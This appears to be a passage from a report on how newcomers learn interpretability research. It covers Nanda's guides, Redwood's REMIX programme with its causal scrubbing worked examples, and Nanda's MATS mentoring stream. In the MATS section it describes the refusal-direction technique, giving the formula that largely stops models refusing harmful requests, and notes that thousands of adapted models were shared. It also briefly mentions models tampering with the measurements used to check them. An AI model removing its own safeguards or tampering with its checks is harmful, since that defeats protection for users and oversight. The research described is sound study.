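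Olah's list includes more exercises that don't depend on a regular mentor. A researcher can note when someone else publishes an idea they also had and compare the outcome with what they expected, which gives them feedback on an entire project without carrying it out. Olah also suggests interviewing researchers about how they choose problems, reading the history of science, and making the best case for a rival group's view of what matters. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he distinguishes taste from technique, such as programming and training models, and says that taste is probably harder to develop.

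Learning to predict a mentor's opinion improves someone's taste only if the mentor has good taste. Olah quotes two researchers who doubt that mentors are a reliable guide. Christian Szegedy said that most of his errors came from listening to criticism from respected mentors, and that his best work was on ideas that everyone had initially dismissed. Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students not to listen to their advisers at all. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's comment but warned of survivorship bias, because people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be asked for their views on research.

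Nanda's position is closer to Olah's. He writes that mentors may speed up learning research taste more than anything else, but that many of them are not great researchers, and that the person doing a project knows far more about it than the mentor. The exercises seem most useful to someone who asks for the mentor's reasons as well as the rating, because they can check the reasons.

In the post on taste, Nanda announced a further post on choosing a research problem, but the fourth post in his published sequence is about writing papers. The September guide partly fills the gap. It advises readers to spend at least an hour writing down ideas, then ask of the best few what success would look like, how surprising it would be if a month's work produced nothing interesting, and what the closest earlier work did. These are good questions, but beginners lack the experience to answer the second.

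### A guide that gives verdicts

Nanda mostly explains how to acquire research taste, while Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another researcher, writes down some of his own in *Two rules for good research taste*. Garriga-Alonso considers taste to be tacit knowledge that people cannot effectively pass on without direct experience, but he thinks he can describe it in general terms.

His first rule is to distrust any research direction that requires a lot of mathematics but offers promise instead of impressive results. His second is to distrust effects that appear only when some quantity is infinite, not just very large. For instance, a theorem may guarantee that a sampling method eventually gives the right average, but in practice researchers have no reliable way to check whether it has run long enough. He also advises building on technology that already works.

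The rules come from a mistake Garriga-Alonso made. He was attracted to Bayesian machine learning because its mathematics was difficult and seemed to lead to truths that few others could reach. He spent years mastering it and concluded that it would never work. He felt that the professors and experienced researchers around him must have known this and had not told him.

A newcomer can learn such rules in a minute and perhaps save years. But readers who haven't made the mistakes themselves can't tell how far to trust the rules. Garriga-Alonso mentions a theory of infinitely wide neural networks that led to a practical method for training real ones. A reader who applied his second rule strictly would have dismissed that theory. His rules are also about machine learning in general, and an interpretability researcher would need different ones, such as a rule for when to distrust a neat circuit.

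### What changed between 2022 and 2025

Nanda's earlier 2022 guide for newcomers is mostly about getting started. Its four steps cover general machine learning, transformers, software and the main concepts of the field, and each comes with a test. The first test, for example, is to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Readers then choose between building on a paper, taking one of the 200 problems on Nanda's list and reading through the literature.

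Several of his main beliefs already appeared there. He told readers to spend at least a third of their time writing code, keep feedback loops short and look for evidence against their own hypotheses.

The 2025 guide covers what happens after the tutorials in much more detail. The ordering of skills, the post-mortems and the taste exercises are new. The time limits are also stricter. In 2022 Nanda suggested trying a different route after several weeks of being stuck, and in 2025 he suggested considering a new project after two days.

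Nanda's practical advice changed with the technology. In 2022 he thought the largest models a newcomer could reasonably study had about 6 or 7 billion parameters. The 2025 guide recommends a service that gives researchers access to the internals of a model with 405 billion parameters. It also recommends using language models at nearly every stage of research.

His advice on research topics changed most. In the 2025 guide, he warns about fads, including small improvements to SAEs and the study of small networks trained on artificial tasks, which had established his own reputation in the field. He still values activation patching, but thinks finding another circuit is no longer enough unless it reveals something deeper about the model.

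This is difficult for beginners because newer subjects, such as why a model behaves strangely after further training, rarely have the clear right answers that artificial tasks do. Nanda puts the warning after the small-project stage because novelty doesn't matter during small projects, so beginners can still practise on unfashionable problems. He also recommends studying models that researchers have trained to keep a secret word, since these are a more current subject and have a known answer.

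In December 2025 Nanda added links to posts on pragmatic interpretability by his team at Google DeepMind. In them, the team reports that the skills and tastes of interpretability researchers transfer well to neglected problems outside the traditional field. Earlier that year, Nanda had written that taste from other fields often transfers poorly into interpretability. Both may be true, since the team was moving to neighbouring problems, while a newcomer may come from pure mathematics or biology. But the team was judging its own work when it reported that the transfer had gone well.

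### Readers' questions and objections

Readers often asked about decisions that the guides tell them to postpone. A recent graduate asked how long to spend choosing between interpretability and other kinds of safety research before learning the basics of one. Nanda replied that trying the work is one of the best ways to choose, and that a weekend project probably teaches more about personal fit than a lot of reading. He added that this helps less with deciding which area matters most. The graduate recognised the problem, having repeatedly abandoned one plan after reading an article that recommended another.

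Another beginner asked how to tell, before running experiments, whether a question is new or its answer is already obvious to experts. Nanda answered that this is basically research taste, and that beginners should not worry about it yet. This fits his ordering of skills, but it does not answer the question for people who have finished a few small projects and have no mentor.

A reader of the post on habits of mind suggested that the phases also have an order of difficulty. The reader had become passable at distillation first, then understanding, exploration and ideation. Nanda agrees that ideation comes last, but he has beginners practise exploration and understanding before they worry about writing. The reader's experience suggests that some people could start writing earlier, which would give them something to show a potential mentor.

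A more substantial objection is that choosing projects for fast feedback, though a good way to learn to do experiments, can leave out engineering skills that a job requires. Nanda advises beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of computing power, because slow experiments mean slow feedback. One reader agreed, but pointed out that work on large groups of processors builds tacit knowledge that employers want. Nanda's guide supports this. He writes that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers, and that he has no great advice on gaining engineering skills beyond working in larger codebases. He suggests programming alongside someone more experienced to pick up tacit knowledge.

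A reader of the 2022 guide objected to choosing research because it is easy or useful for some task. The reader argued that both criteria let incentives distort the work, and that researchers should aim to know true things about models. Nanda's later advice gives usefulness more weight, partly as a way to check whether findings are true. If a method outperforms a strong baseline on a real task, he takes this as evidence that the researcher has learned something real.

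### One author's preferences

Nobody has tested whether following these guides makes people better researchers. The evidence for them is Nanda's experience as a supervisor, and he presents his advice as one person's opinion. He describes the September guide as highly opinionated, says there is no single correct way to learn research, and apologises for linking so often to his own work.

These warnings matter because Nanda also contributed to the patching guides, the best-known list of problems and ARENA's exercises, and newcomers pass his views on. *The Field at a Glance* (2026), a newcomer's notes on the state of the field, begins by acknowledging that its views draw heavily on his writing, as well as on conversations with professors at Yale. Someone who finds the same advice in all these places may think several experts reached it independently.

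Relying on one author is riskier for advice that takes longer to check. Anyone can test within a day whether a steering vector needs a different strength, but it takes years to find out whether a line of research was a fad. Nanda's own judgement of several lines of research changed between 2022 and 2025.

LessWrong's *Research Taste* page lists guides by other people, including Ethan Perez's tips for empirical alignment research, Paul Christiano's account of his methodology and Mark Xu's advice on theoretical research. Most of these are about AI safety research in general, so they don't cover when to distrust a patch or a probe. But at least one other author supports Nanda's most basic recommendation, to start experimenting early. One title on the list, from January 2023, advises machine learning researchers to "touch reality as soon as possible".

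## Redwood Research's REMIX: a written test for explanations and a month of group research

In his guides, Nanda advises newcomers to show a skeptical colleague any result that looks too good. Redwood Research planned to bring several dozen newcomers to REMIX, a programme it ran in Berkeley in the winter of 2022 to 2023. Such reviews are harder to arrange for that many people at once, and Redwood intended to check much of their work with a written test called causal scrubbing.

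### A month of research in parallel

Redwood expected to accept 30 to 50 people for at least a month each. It paid them for their time and covered housing and travel. Applicants needed Python and linear algebra but no interpretability experience. Redwood was keen on people who had done empirical science in any field, such as economics or biology.

Redwood mainly wanted to produce many more explanations like that of the Mary and John circuit, which its own researchers had found. With more examples, it could see whether different models do the same task in the same way and how well existing techniques worked. It also hoped to hire some participants and to practise running a large joint project. Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, thought the research alone would probably justify the program. But he saw strong reasons to doubt this, and the value of training people was also part of the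 decision to run it.

The first week was a course, with a prepared curriculum and work in pairs:

- **Monday:** use Redwood's software to read and change a model's activations
- **Tuesday:** replicate results about induction heads in a small language model
- **Wednesday:** apply causal scrubbing to the same heads
- **Thursday:** replicate Redwood's tests of a model that checks brackets
- **Friday:** replicate some of the Mary and John results

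After that, small groups would do their own research on model behaviours, probably in GPT-2 small, present their findings and criticise one another's. Redwood's staff would direct the research by default. Redwood also wanted some participants to arrive early, stay for about two months and lead teams, so a newcomer's team leader might have started only a few weeks earlier.

Redwood had previously thought research by so many people would be unreliable, because the field had no clear standard of evidence. A reviewer had to understand both the behaviour and the proposed explanation in depth before judging whether they matched. Causal scrubbing was supposed to make reviewing much faster. Participants could explore with any technique they liked, but Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious work submitted for internal review.

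### How causal scrubbing works

An explanation of a model implies that some of its activations are interchangeable. If a head does nothing except detect whether a sentence contains a question mark, its output on one question should work just as well in any other. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns this idea into a procedure. One of its examples is a network that reads three numbers, and a simplified version goes like this:

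1. **State the hypothesis.** Part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, and part B checks the second number. Part D combines the two checks and reports whether either succeeded. Part C and the third number don't matter.
2. **Work out which swaps it permits.** On the input (5, 6, 7), A's output should be interchangeable with its output on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's output should be interchangeable with its output on any input at all.
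3. **Make all the swaps together.** The algorithm starts at the network's output and works backwards, picking a random permitted input for each part. A, B and C may all end up running on different inputs.
4. **Measure what survives.** The researcher repeats this many times and compares the average loss, a measure of error, with the loss of the untouched network.

Ordinary activation patching usually changes one component at a time, whereas causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation and gives it a single score:

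share recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is the loss when the researcher makes the swaps at random, without regard to any hypothesis. A score of 100% means the permitted swaps did no harm on average, and 0% means they did as much harm as random ones. The score can fall outside this range.

Redwood replaces a part's activations with those from other real inputs, rather than with zeros, because researchers usually hypothesize that the part carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model could do without it. An activation from another input has the usual size and form but no connection with the right answer.

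### Induction heads: from 35% to 86%

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard account of these heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. According to this account, when a text contains "Mary Smith", a first-layer head records at "Smith" that "Mary" came just before it. When "Mary" appears again, an induction head in the second layer finds this record and copies "Smith".

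To do this, the induction head needs a query (what to search for from the current position), a key at each earlier position for the query to match, and a value (the information the head copies). Redwood's researchers tested their claims about these three separately, then together.

| What the induction heads depend on, according to the hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
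| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the first-layer heads' average attention to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the exact behaviour of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but three heads always attend to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

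The model's loss was 0.160 on the chosen text, and 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs came from unrelated text. A score of 35% therefore corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

The researchers learned from the first row that the standard account was wrong or incomplete and that its weakest claim was about queries, but not what was missing. They guessed that the heads might match several tokens in a row, which earlier work had mentioned. They made the next improvement after looking at attention patterns and noticing that some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current word. The previous hypothesis had averaged each head's attention over many texts, which hides this pattern because the copies are in different places each time. The researchers used the test to check whether each guess had helped, but a newcomer with the same software and the same score of 35% would still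 have had to guess what was missing.

They also had to decide how much to claim. The hypothesis that scored 91% let four heads run normally, so it explained little about what those heads do. The researchers preferred a more specific one that scored 86%. The score alone isn't enough to choose between hypotheses, since a hypothesis that every part of the model matters permits no swaps and so scores 100%.

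Redwood described the first experiment to some of the researchers who had published the standard account, and they guessed roughly how low the score would be. They evidently knew that the account left a lot out. Someone who had learned about induction heads only from papers would probably have guessed a much higher score.

### The bracket checker: how good is 72%?

The second model classifies strings of brackets as balanced, such as "(())", or unbalanced, such as "())(". Redwood first hypothesized that two of the model's heads compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third reads from right to left and checks that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the model's performance. The score rose to 93% when Redwood added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket.

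The simpler check and the true one agree on most strings, so a score of 88% did not clearly show that the hypothesis needed this change. The researchers could see the difference in a plot of one head's output, which showed that the head treated strings beginning with a closing bracket as unbalanced.

They then added claims about how the heads get their information, which permitted more swaps and so made the test stricter:

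| Claims tested | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 93% |
| Also where the first two heads get their information | 88% |
| Also where the third head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims | 72% |

The baseline makes a score of 72% look better than it is. The original model is so confident that shuffling its answers produces a loss of 4.30. The scrubbed model, which recovered 72%, had a loss of 1.22, but a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the true share in the data, would have a loss of only 0.57. Yet the scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The explanation can look worthless or moderately good depending on the measure, and a group at REMIX with a similar score would have needed somebody to explain this.

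### False explanations that pass

Redwood said from the start that causal scrubbing could reject an explanation but never confirm one. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, written with access to Redwood's code and REMIX materials, shows how a false explanation can get a perfect score. The paper tests the method on small programs whose workings were already known. The method did well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, giving worse scores to hypotheses that got more of the order wrong.

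Another program adds up four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2. Its answers are always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number, which permits swapping a 1 for a −1:

- For 4, 9, 6 and 1, the right answer is 20. Swapping the 1 for −1 makes the program answer 20, so the error falls from 2 to 0.
- For 4, 9, 6 and −1, the right answer is 18. Swapping the −1 for 1 makes it answer 22, so the error rises from 2 to 4.

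Each of these happens a quarter of the time. In the other half of cases the replacement is the same number, so the error stays at 2. The average error is therefore still 2, and the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

The swaps help on some inputs and do equal harm on others, so checking each input separately would reveal the problem. Redwood's researchers told the post's authors that they had also started doing this. As a stricter remedy, Shlegeris suggested looking for the permitted swaps that make a hypothesis look worst instead of choosing swaps at random. One of the authors agreed this would avoid the failures in their main examples, but expected it to fail in other ways and to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

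A reader proposed comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original's. Someone replied in the comments that this would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise in the model, even if it correctly explained why the model performs well. The best version of the test therefore depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

Causal scrubbing can also accept vague explanations. For positive numbers, a program that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y gives the same answers as one that checks whether x is greater than y, so causal scrubbing accepts "it checks whether x is greater than y" as an explanation of the first program. This correctly describes what the program computes, but a reader could easily think it describes how the program computes it. Redwood had already acknowledged this limit, which can be addressed by making claims about smaller parts of the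 program.

*Causal Scrubbing* gives one number for a whole explanation. A later paper by other researchers, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, splits the idea of a circuit into several formal claims, such as that it contains no unnecessary parts, and provides a statistical test for each. Removing 20% of the connections from each of two published circuits made little difference to how well they imitated the model. A newcomer could run such a test without help and learn that a circuit is too large, but wouldn't learn what the remaining parts do.

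### What came out of REMIX

The clearest published result connected with the programme is a tool that automates part of the search for circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) thanks Redwood for supporting the work through REMIX, and credits Oliver Hayman with an earlier prototype built during the programme.

When Redwood published causal scrubbing, one reader hoped REMIX would show whether causal scrubbing could also find circuits. Someone replied that this was already fairly easy, because a researcher could swap each head's output in turn, keep the heads that matter most, then repeat the process for the parts that feed into them. The automated tool searches in roughly this way. One of its authors wrote that causal scrubbing had inspired it, and that the tool was suited to developing a hypothesis and causal scrubbing to testing it.

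This makes it easier to find a better explanation after rejecting one, because a newcomer can now get a list of candidate components from software. But the list has no labels. For the bracket checker, it would include the heads but nothing about opening brackets, so somebody still has to work out what each component does.

Little else about REMIX is public. Redwood Research's page on the programme describes what the organisation hoped to learn but doesn't report what the groups found. One participant wrote afterwards that the month had shown them how much better life could be, but didn't describe the research. Without a list of projects, outsiders can't tell how many explanations passed the test, or how much help the groups needed to improve those that failed.

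The projects may still have gone well, since Redwood often left work unpublished, including most of the interpretability research by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing. Participants may also have learned skills they used elsewhere.

### Why Redwood stopped

While REMIX was running, Redwood's leaders were losing confidence in the kind of research it taught. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt date much of this change to late 2022. During a week's break in the programme that December, Shlegeris, who had been giving talks there, wondered whether mechanistic interpretability made sense. Greenblatt recalls that they had already become much more pessimistic before the programme began.

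One reason was the scores, which looked unimpressive even for several published explanations that Redwood's staff had believed were good. Variengien, who had helped find the Mary and John circuit, tested it by leaving the circuit's heads and all the MLPs intact and feeding the rest of the model sentences with different names. Shlegeris later called the results for that circuit mediocre.

A few months after publishing the method, he also wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew what the scores meant. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. But with scores such as 20% or 50%, he couldn't tell whether an explanation was mostly right with small gaps or too incomplete to be useful.

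Greenblatt had meanwhile been studying how small language models choose between "is" and "was". He picked this question because the choice accounts for a relatively large share of a model's errors, not because he expected a neat answer. After reading a lot of text and breaking the models' calculations into parts, he found a huge number of small rules of thumb and no simple way to summarise them. His models had only two to four layers, so larger ones may differ, though he suspects size mostly doesn't help.

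Shlegeris had raised the same worry in the call for REMIX participants. He called the existing work "streetlight interpretability" because researchers had selected behaviours they expected to be easy to explain. The programme's first week used three such behaviours, which made sense for teaching. A participant who then chose a behaviour at random might not have found a comparably simple explanation. In that case, causal scrubbing would have given a low score without showing whether the participant had missed a simple explanation or none existed.

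Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months later. In a later review of *Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris called it a solid contribution whose main value was its negative results, and wished Redwood had never tried to produce faithful explanations. On the podcast, he and Greenblatt suggest Redwood should probably not have done interpretability at all, though Shlegeris still thinks the field may be worthwhile for other reasons. If Redwood had continued, he would have preferred it to work like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things, measuring them simply and reporting what they see.

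These judgements are about a research direction, and the doubts began before REMIX had finished, so they don't show how well it trained people. They also depend on the goal, since 35% is reason for disappointment if you want a complete explanation but may not be if you want to know which heads matter. Shlegeris now recommends judging methods by whether they help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

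## Supervised research: Neel Nanda's MATS stream

Nanda takes on about eight people at a time and meets them every week, whereas Redwood's leaders planned to support several dozen newcomers with a small staff and a written test. His mentees come to him through MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors for about three months. MATS calls its participants fellows, and the group under one mentor or mentoring team a stream.

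Nanda's stream is a good place to look for what supervision adds, since he also wrote much of the field's public teaching material. In 2025 he gave applicants a text file of about 600,000 tokens to load into a language model, containing key papers, ARENA's tutorials and his own posts. If people who have all this still gain something from the stream, the gain may come from Nanda's teaching, but it may also come from the money, colleagues and well-known co-author they get.

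### From application to paper

Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gives these dates for the summer 2026 round:

- **Application:** due 23 December 2025
- **Exploration phase:** 2 February to 6 March, online, for about 32 people
- **Research phase:** 1 June to 21 August, in person, for about eight of them

The previous round had the same stages and numbers, and Nanda described it in detail. Applicants chose a mechanistic interpretability problem and worked on it for about 12 hours, or 20 at most. They could study beforehand for as long as they liked and spend up to two more hours writing a summary. Nanda encouraged them to use language models because he wanted to see how well they did research with the tools they would actually have. In his ideal application, the applicant taught him something new by stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence for and against it,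 and explaining the result clearly.

The public exercises can prepare someone to start the application project. One applicant's *august 2025 review* (2025) describes rebuilding GPT-2 and working through most of ARENA's interpretability chapter, then starting an application project on models trained to keep a secret word. The project felt to the applicant like a natural continuation of the exercises.

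In the exploration phase, participants spend three weeks part-time on reading, talks and projects that last a few days. They then spend two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chooses people for the next phase largely on the results. Participants receive a stipend through MATS but little structure, and Nanda warns that he is only one person working with more than 30 participants. Some find the competition very stressful.

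The eight fellows who continue are paired up, and each pair writes a paper. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week and answers some questions on Slack. Many fellows stay for an optional extension of three to twelve months to finish the paper, and sometimes write a second.

The stream's stages have changed less than its research. The current MATS page about the stream, *Neel Nanda*, describes projects such as detecting deception, explaining why a model did something that looks concerning, and stopping models from realising that they are being tested. Fellows can look inside the model or just read and edit its written reasoning, depending on the problem. MATS now lists Nanda in London, whereas the previous round's research phase took place in Berkeley.

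### What a mentor does

Over the 12 weeks, a pair of fellows gets about 18 hours of scheduled time with Nanda, or roughly 2% of their combined hours if both work 40 hours a week. In his September 2025 guide, Nanda lists what a good mentor can do. He doesn't separate help that teaches fellows something from help that doesn't, but the difference affects what they can do on their own after the meetings end.

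| What the mentor does | Main effect | What the fellow keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests research ideas | Substitutes for a skill | A project, but little practice at finding one |
| Helps decide which experiments to run | Substitutes at first | Some judgement, if the mentor explains the reasons |
| Presses for a change of direction | Substitutes for a skill | Time saved, and an example of when to stop |
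| Gives opinions to predict and imitate | Passes on a skill | Better intuitions, if the mentor's are good |
| Points to relevant papers and baselines | Substitutes for knowledge | Knowledge of those papers |
| Finds flaws in results | Does both | A corrected result, and a check to use next time |
| Names skills the fellow didn't know were missing | Passes on a skill | Something specific to practise |
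| Helps explain the work | Passes on a skill | A comparison between the first draft and the final one |
| Keeps the fellow motivated and accountable | Substitutes for self-discipline | Perhaps better habits |
| Gives references | Gives access to jobs | A trusted recommendation |

Nanda explained to 80,000 Hours why so little of his time can be enough. Most of a project is coding, which he has no time to do for his fellows, but he can set priorities and judge ideas in a few minutes. A newcomer would need years to learn to do either as well as he does, so it makes sense for the mentor to handle these decisions and leave the coding to the fellow.

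Nanda thinks pressing his fellows to change direction is one of the most valuable things he does for them. His guide already tells readers to consider a new project after two days without learning anything, but a fellow can know this rule and still not notice that it applies to a project they have become attached to. Polanyi's medical students similarly can't yet recognise a case of something they have read about.

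This kind of help teaches a fellow only if they work out why the mentor disagreed. Nanda's exercises in predicting a mentor's answers are meant to encourage this. A fellow who just follows his advice might produce a good paper without improving their judgement much.

It is harder for a guide to replace a mentor who points out missing skills, because newcomers don't recognise the skills Nanda has in mind as skills.

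MATS also employs research managers, who can hold fellows accountable without being experts. In *about my job research manager*, one of them describes meeting each fellow for about half an hour a week to look for weaknesses in their plans, set goals with them and help them prepare for meetings with the mentor. Some of the benefit that outsiders might credit to the mentor therefore comes from the manager.

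Nanda thinks most references are nearly useless because their writers exaggerate, unless the person hiring already knows and trusts the writer. A recommendation from a mentor whom AI companies know can therefore get a fellow hired, which is a separate benefit from becoming a better researcher.

Fellows also get information from one another. *The serious people are in War Mode*, by someone who attended MATS in another stream from January to March 2026, says that casual conversations at dinner saved the author from pursuing two good ideas that other groups were already working on. That work was still unpublished, so a newcomer could not have learned of it from published guides.

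### How the refusal paper changed direction

The stream's most cited paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), shows that a fellow can make the most important decision. It came out of the winter 2023–24 stream, with Wes Gurnee as a second supervisor, and examines how language models refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions.

The researchers found a direction as in the happiness exercise in Nanda's guide, but with harmful and harmless requests instead of happy and sad prompts. They then removed the part of every activation that lay along it:

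new activation = activation − (activation · r) r

Here r is the direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (5, 0), and r were (0.6, 0.8). The product in brackets would be 3, and the new activation would be (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r. Without this component, the models largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests too.

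Nanda later recalled that the project set out to find the circuit behind refusal. Andy Arditi, one of the fellows, proposed, as a fallback, using some partial results to switch refusal off. Nanda didn't expect the paper to have much influence, because he thought researchers already assumed that most concepts correspond to single directions. The paper has since received more than 400 citations. People have also shared about 5,000 models whose names refer to an adaptation of the technique.

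He also misjudged the consequences of publishing. Anyone could already retrain an open model cheaply to stop it refusing, so he assumed few people would want another method. Many did, probably because the new one was easier and cheaper.

A newcomer could have learned this technique from a paragraph. Choosing to use it on refusal took judgement, which came from the fellow, and Nanda underrated the result. The paper's success is therefore poor evidence that he passed on his taste. He may still have contributed a good deal, since retrospectives rarely record a mentor's weekly questions and objections.

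*The serious people are in War Mode*, written by a fellow, shows more clearly how mentors change decisions. The fellow's stream, Team Shard, was run by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. Every Thursday, the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present their experiments and plan the next ones. In these meetings, they sometimes learned that a whole day's work could never have succeeded. This was unpleasant, but they found out within a week, while someone working alone might take months.

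Even so, the author repeated some mistakes in setting up experiments, each time believing it would be the last, and regretted not keeping a log of them.

### What the fellows achieved

By August 2025 Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He also counted 15 papers at top conferences. Seven former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. MATS now says he has worked with about 60 people.

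Nanda told applicants that all recent fellows had published a paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning conference, though the wording in a footnote was "almost all". Either rate would be impressive. As a rough comparison, MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that about 77% of the 73 people who last took part in cohorts 7.0 or 7.1 had at least one publication of any kind. The MATS figure covers fellows in every field, including policy, where conference papers are less common. Later cohorts had lower rates, mainly because they'd had less time to publish.

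A published paper may also be wrong. Nanda writes that he is sure at least one paper he co-wrote in the past year or two is substantially false.

The most informative figure about teaching seems to be from MATS 8.0, in summer 2025, when five of Nanda's eight fellows had little earlier experience of interpretability. Halfway through the programme, he reported that they were doing very well. By contrast, Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels had each written several strong interpretability papers before joining his stream. According to Nanda, both said that he still added "a fair amount of value". Fellows have told him that he is good at finding flaws, generating ideas and motivating people, but that he can be blunt and expects them to work independently.

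Little experience of interpretability doesn't mean little experience of research. Nanda listed the backgrounds of 33 fellows from his four most recent cohorts:

- 13 had studied or worked in machine learning at graduate level, as master's students, doctoral students, recent graduates or a postdoctoral researcher.
- Seven were undergraduates.
- Five had been software engineers.
- Three were independent researchers.
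- The other five were two quantitative traders, a former entrepreneur, a physics doctoral student and a neuroscience postdoctoral researcher.

All of them had also completed the application project and the two-week sprint before the research phase began. A newcomer in Nanda's stream has therefore already done well in two small pieces of interpretability work.

### Teaching, selection and money

Nanda chooses people by watching them do the work he will later supervise. The application removes many candidates, and about a quarter of those who enter the exploration phase go on to the research phase. Watching them work is probably a fair way to find promising researchers without impressive CVs, but it makes their success hard to interpret, because some of those chosen would surely have written good papers elsewhere.

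MATS has compared Nanda's choices with its general screening. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 120 received offers. In the general screening, language models scored applicants on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and about 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors.

MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 of Nanda's trainees who also went through this process:

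| Group | People | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's trainees who passed the general screening | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Nanda's trainees who failed it | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Other technical applicants who failed it and got no special exemption | 892 | 0 |

The difference between the last two rows may reflect selection rather than the exploration phase. Nanda runs his own selection process, and his stream may have ranked some of the eight. Mentors also had little chance to judge the 892, because streams invited only 11 of them to a work test. The numbers suggest that Nanda looks for something the general score doesn't capture, but they aren't evidence that he taught it.

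Within MATS as a whole, applications predict later performance poorly. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. A coding test predicted who got in, but not how well mentors thought they did. These results don't show that selection is unimportant, because the people MATS rejected have no mentor ratings. Similarly, height would predict little about success among professional basketball players, because they are all tall.

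Comparing people just above and just below Nanda's cut after the sprint would give better evidence of what the research phase adds, but the result would be hard to interpret because those who miss the cut still get help. In MATS 8.0, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. A small difference between the groups could mean either that the research phase adds little or that both groups benefited from supervision.

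Money is another explanation. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. The Team Shard fellow had thought an ordinary salary would cover the experiments, but came to think that serious work needs funding. At the time, MATS budgeted $1,000 a week per fellow for computing, and the fellow and a teammate asked for another $3,000, which gave them about $27,000 over 12 weeks. The fellow also estimated that most participants worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and a few more at weekends, which few people with another job could do.

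Nanda's reputation attracts strong applicants and probably gets their papers more readers. The programme's name helps too. The Team Shard fellow found that mentioning MATS led to conversations and opportunities that weren't available before. In MATS's survey, alumni most often credited the programme with giving them connections and a stronger CV, ahead of developing their skills directly.

Finally, the five inexperienced fellows in MATS 8.0 had better AI tools than Nanda's earlier fellows. In mid-2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that language models had become far more useful to newcomers in the previous six to 12 months, particularly for coding.

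Nanda's supervision probably still has some value. When he started supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made, and experienced researchers have little obvious reason to join the stream unless they expect to gain something. But good papers are better evidence that he helps fellows make good research decisions than that he teaches them to make those decisions themselves, because his advice can improve a paper even if the fellow learns nothing from it. Assessing what fellows learned would require looking at the first projects they chose and carried out without him.

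### Mentors with too little time

When Nanda has eight fellows in four pairs, his meetings take six hours a week, which he fits into one evening. In July 2025 he had about 16 fellows because earlier ones had stayed on, and he called this "kind of an issue". Meeting that many on the same schedule would take 12 hours a week, on top of running a team at Google DeepMind. He had earlier mentored nine people at once, as he discussed in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*.

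To cope, Nanda often doesn't read his fellows' code and hopes that it isn't full of bugs. He can still ask whether a result makes sense, but he may miss a mistake that produces a believable result. He also tries to choose people who can work well without him. A newcomer who needs close help with programming would therefore get less from this stream than from ARENA's teaching assistants.

In Team Shard, another MATS stream, Turner and Cloud had their fellows spend about five of the 12 weeks on small experiments before settling on a project, whereas most streams seem to spend no more than two. This presumably gave them more practice at choosing a problem but less time to finish one. Both mentors had full-time jobs and were usually unavailable between meetings, so the fellow who described the stream advises answering their Slack messages quickly, while they are still free to reply.

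Conmy, who now mentors at MATS, holds a one-hour group meeting each week and arranges others as needed. He enjoys being closely involved and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to carry one out quickly (MATS, *Arthur Conmy*). Like Nanda, he would rather contribute judgement than teach basic technical skills. Mentors can do this partly because applicants can learn the basics from public exercises before they arrive.

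Nanda tells people looking for a mentor not to start with the most famous researchers. He thinks supervising well is a different skill from doing good research, and that well-known supervisors are often the worst because they have so little time. He recommends writing to the first authors of papers instead of the senior researchers listed last, and privately asking a prospective supervisor's students what the supervision is like. As a more approachable example, he named Engels, who had recently joined his team and was happy to receive such emails.

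### Former fellows as mentors

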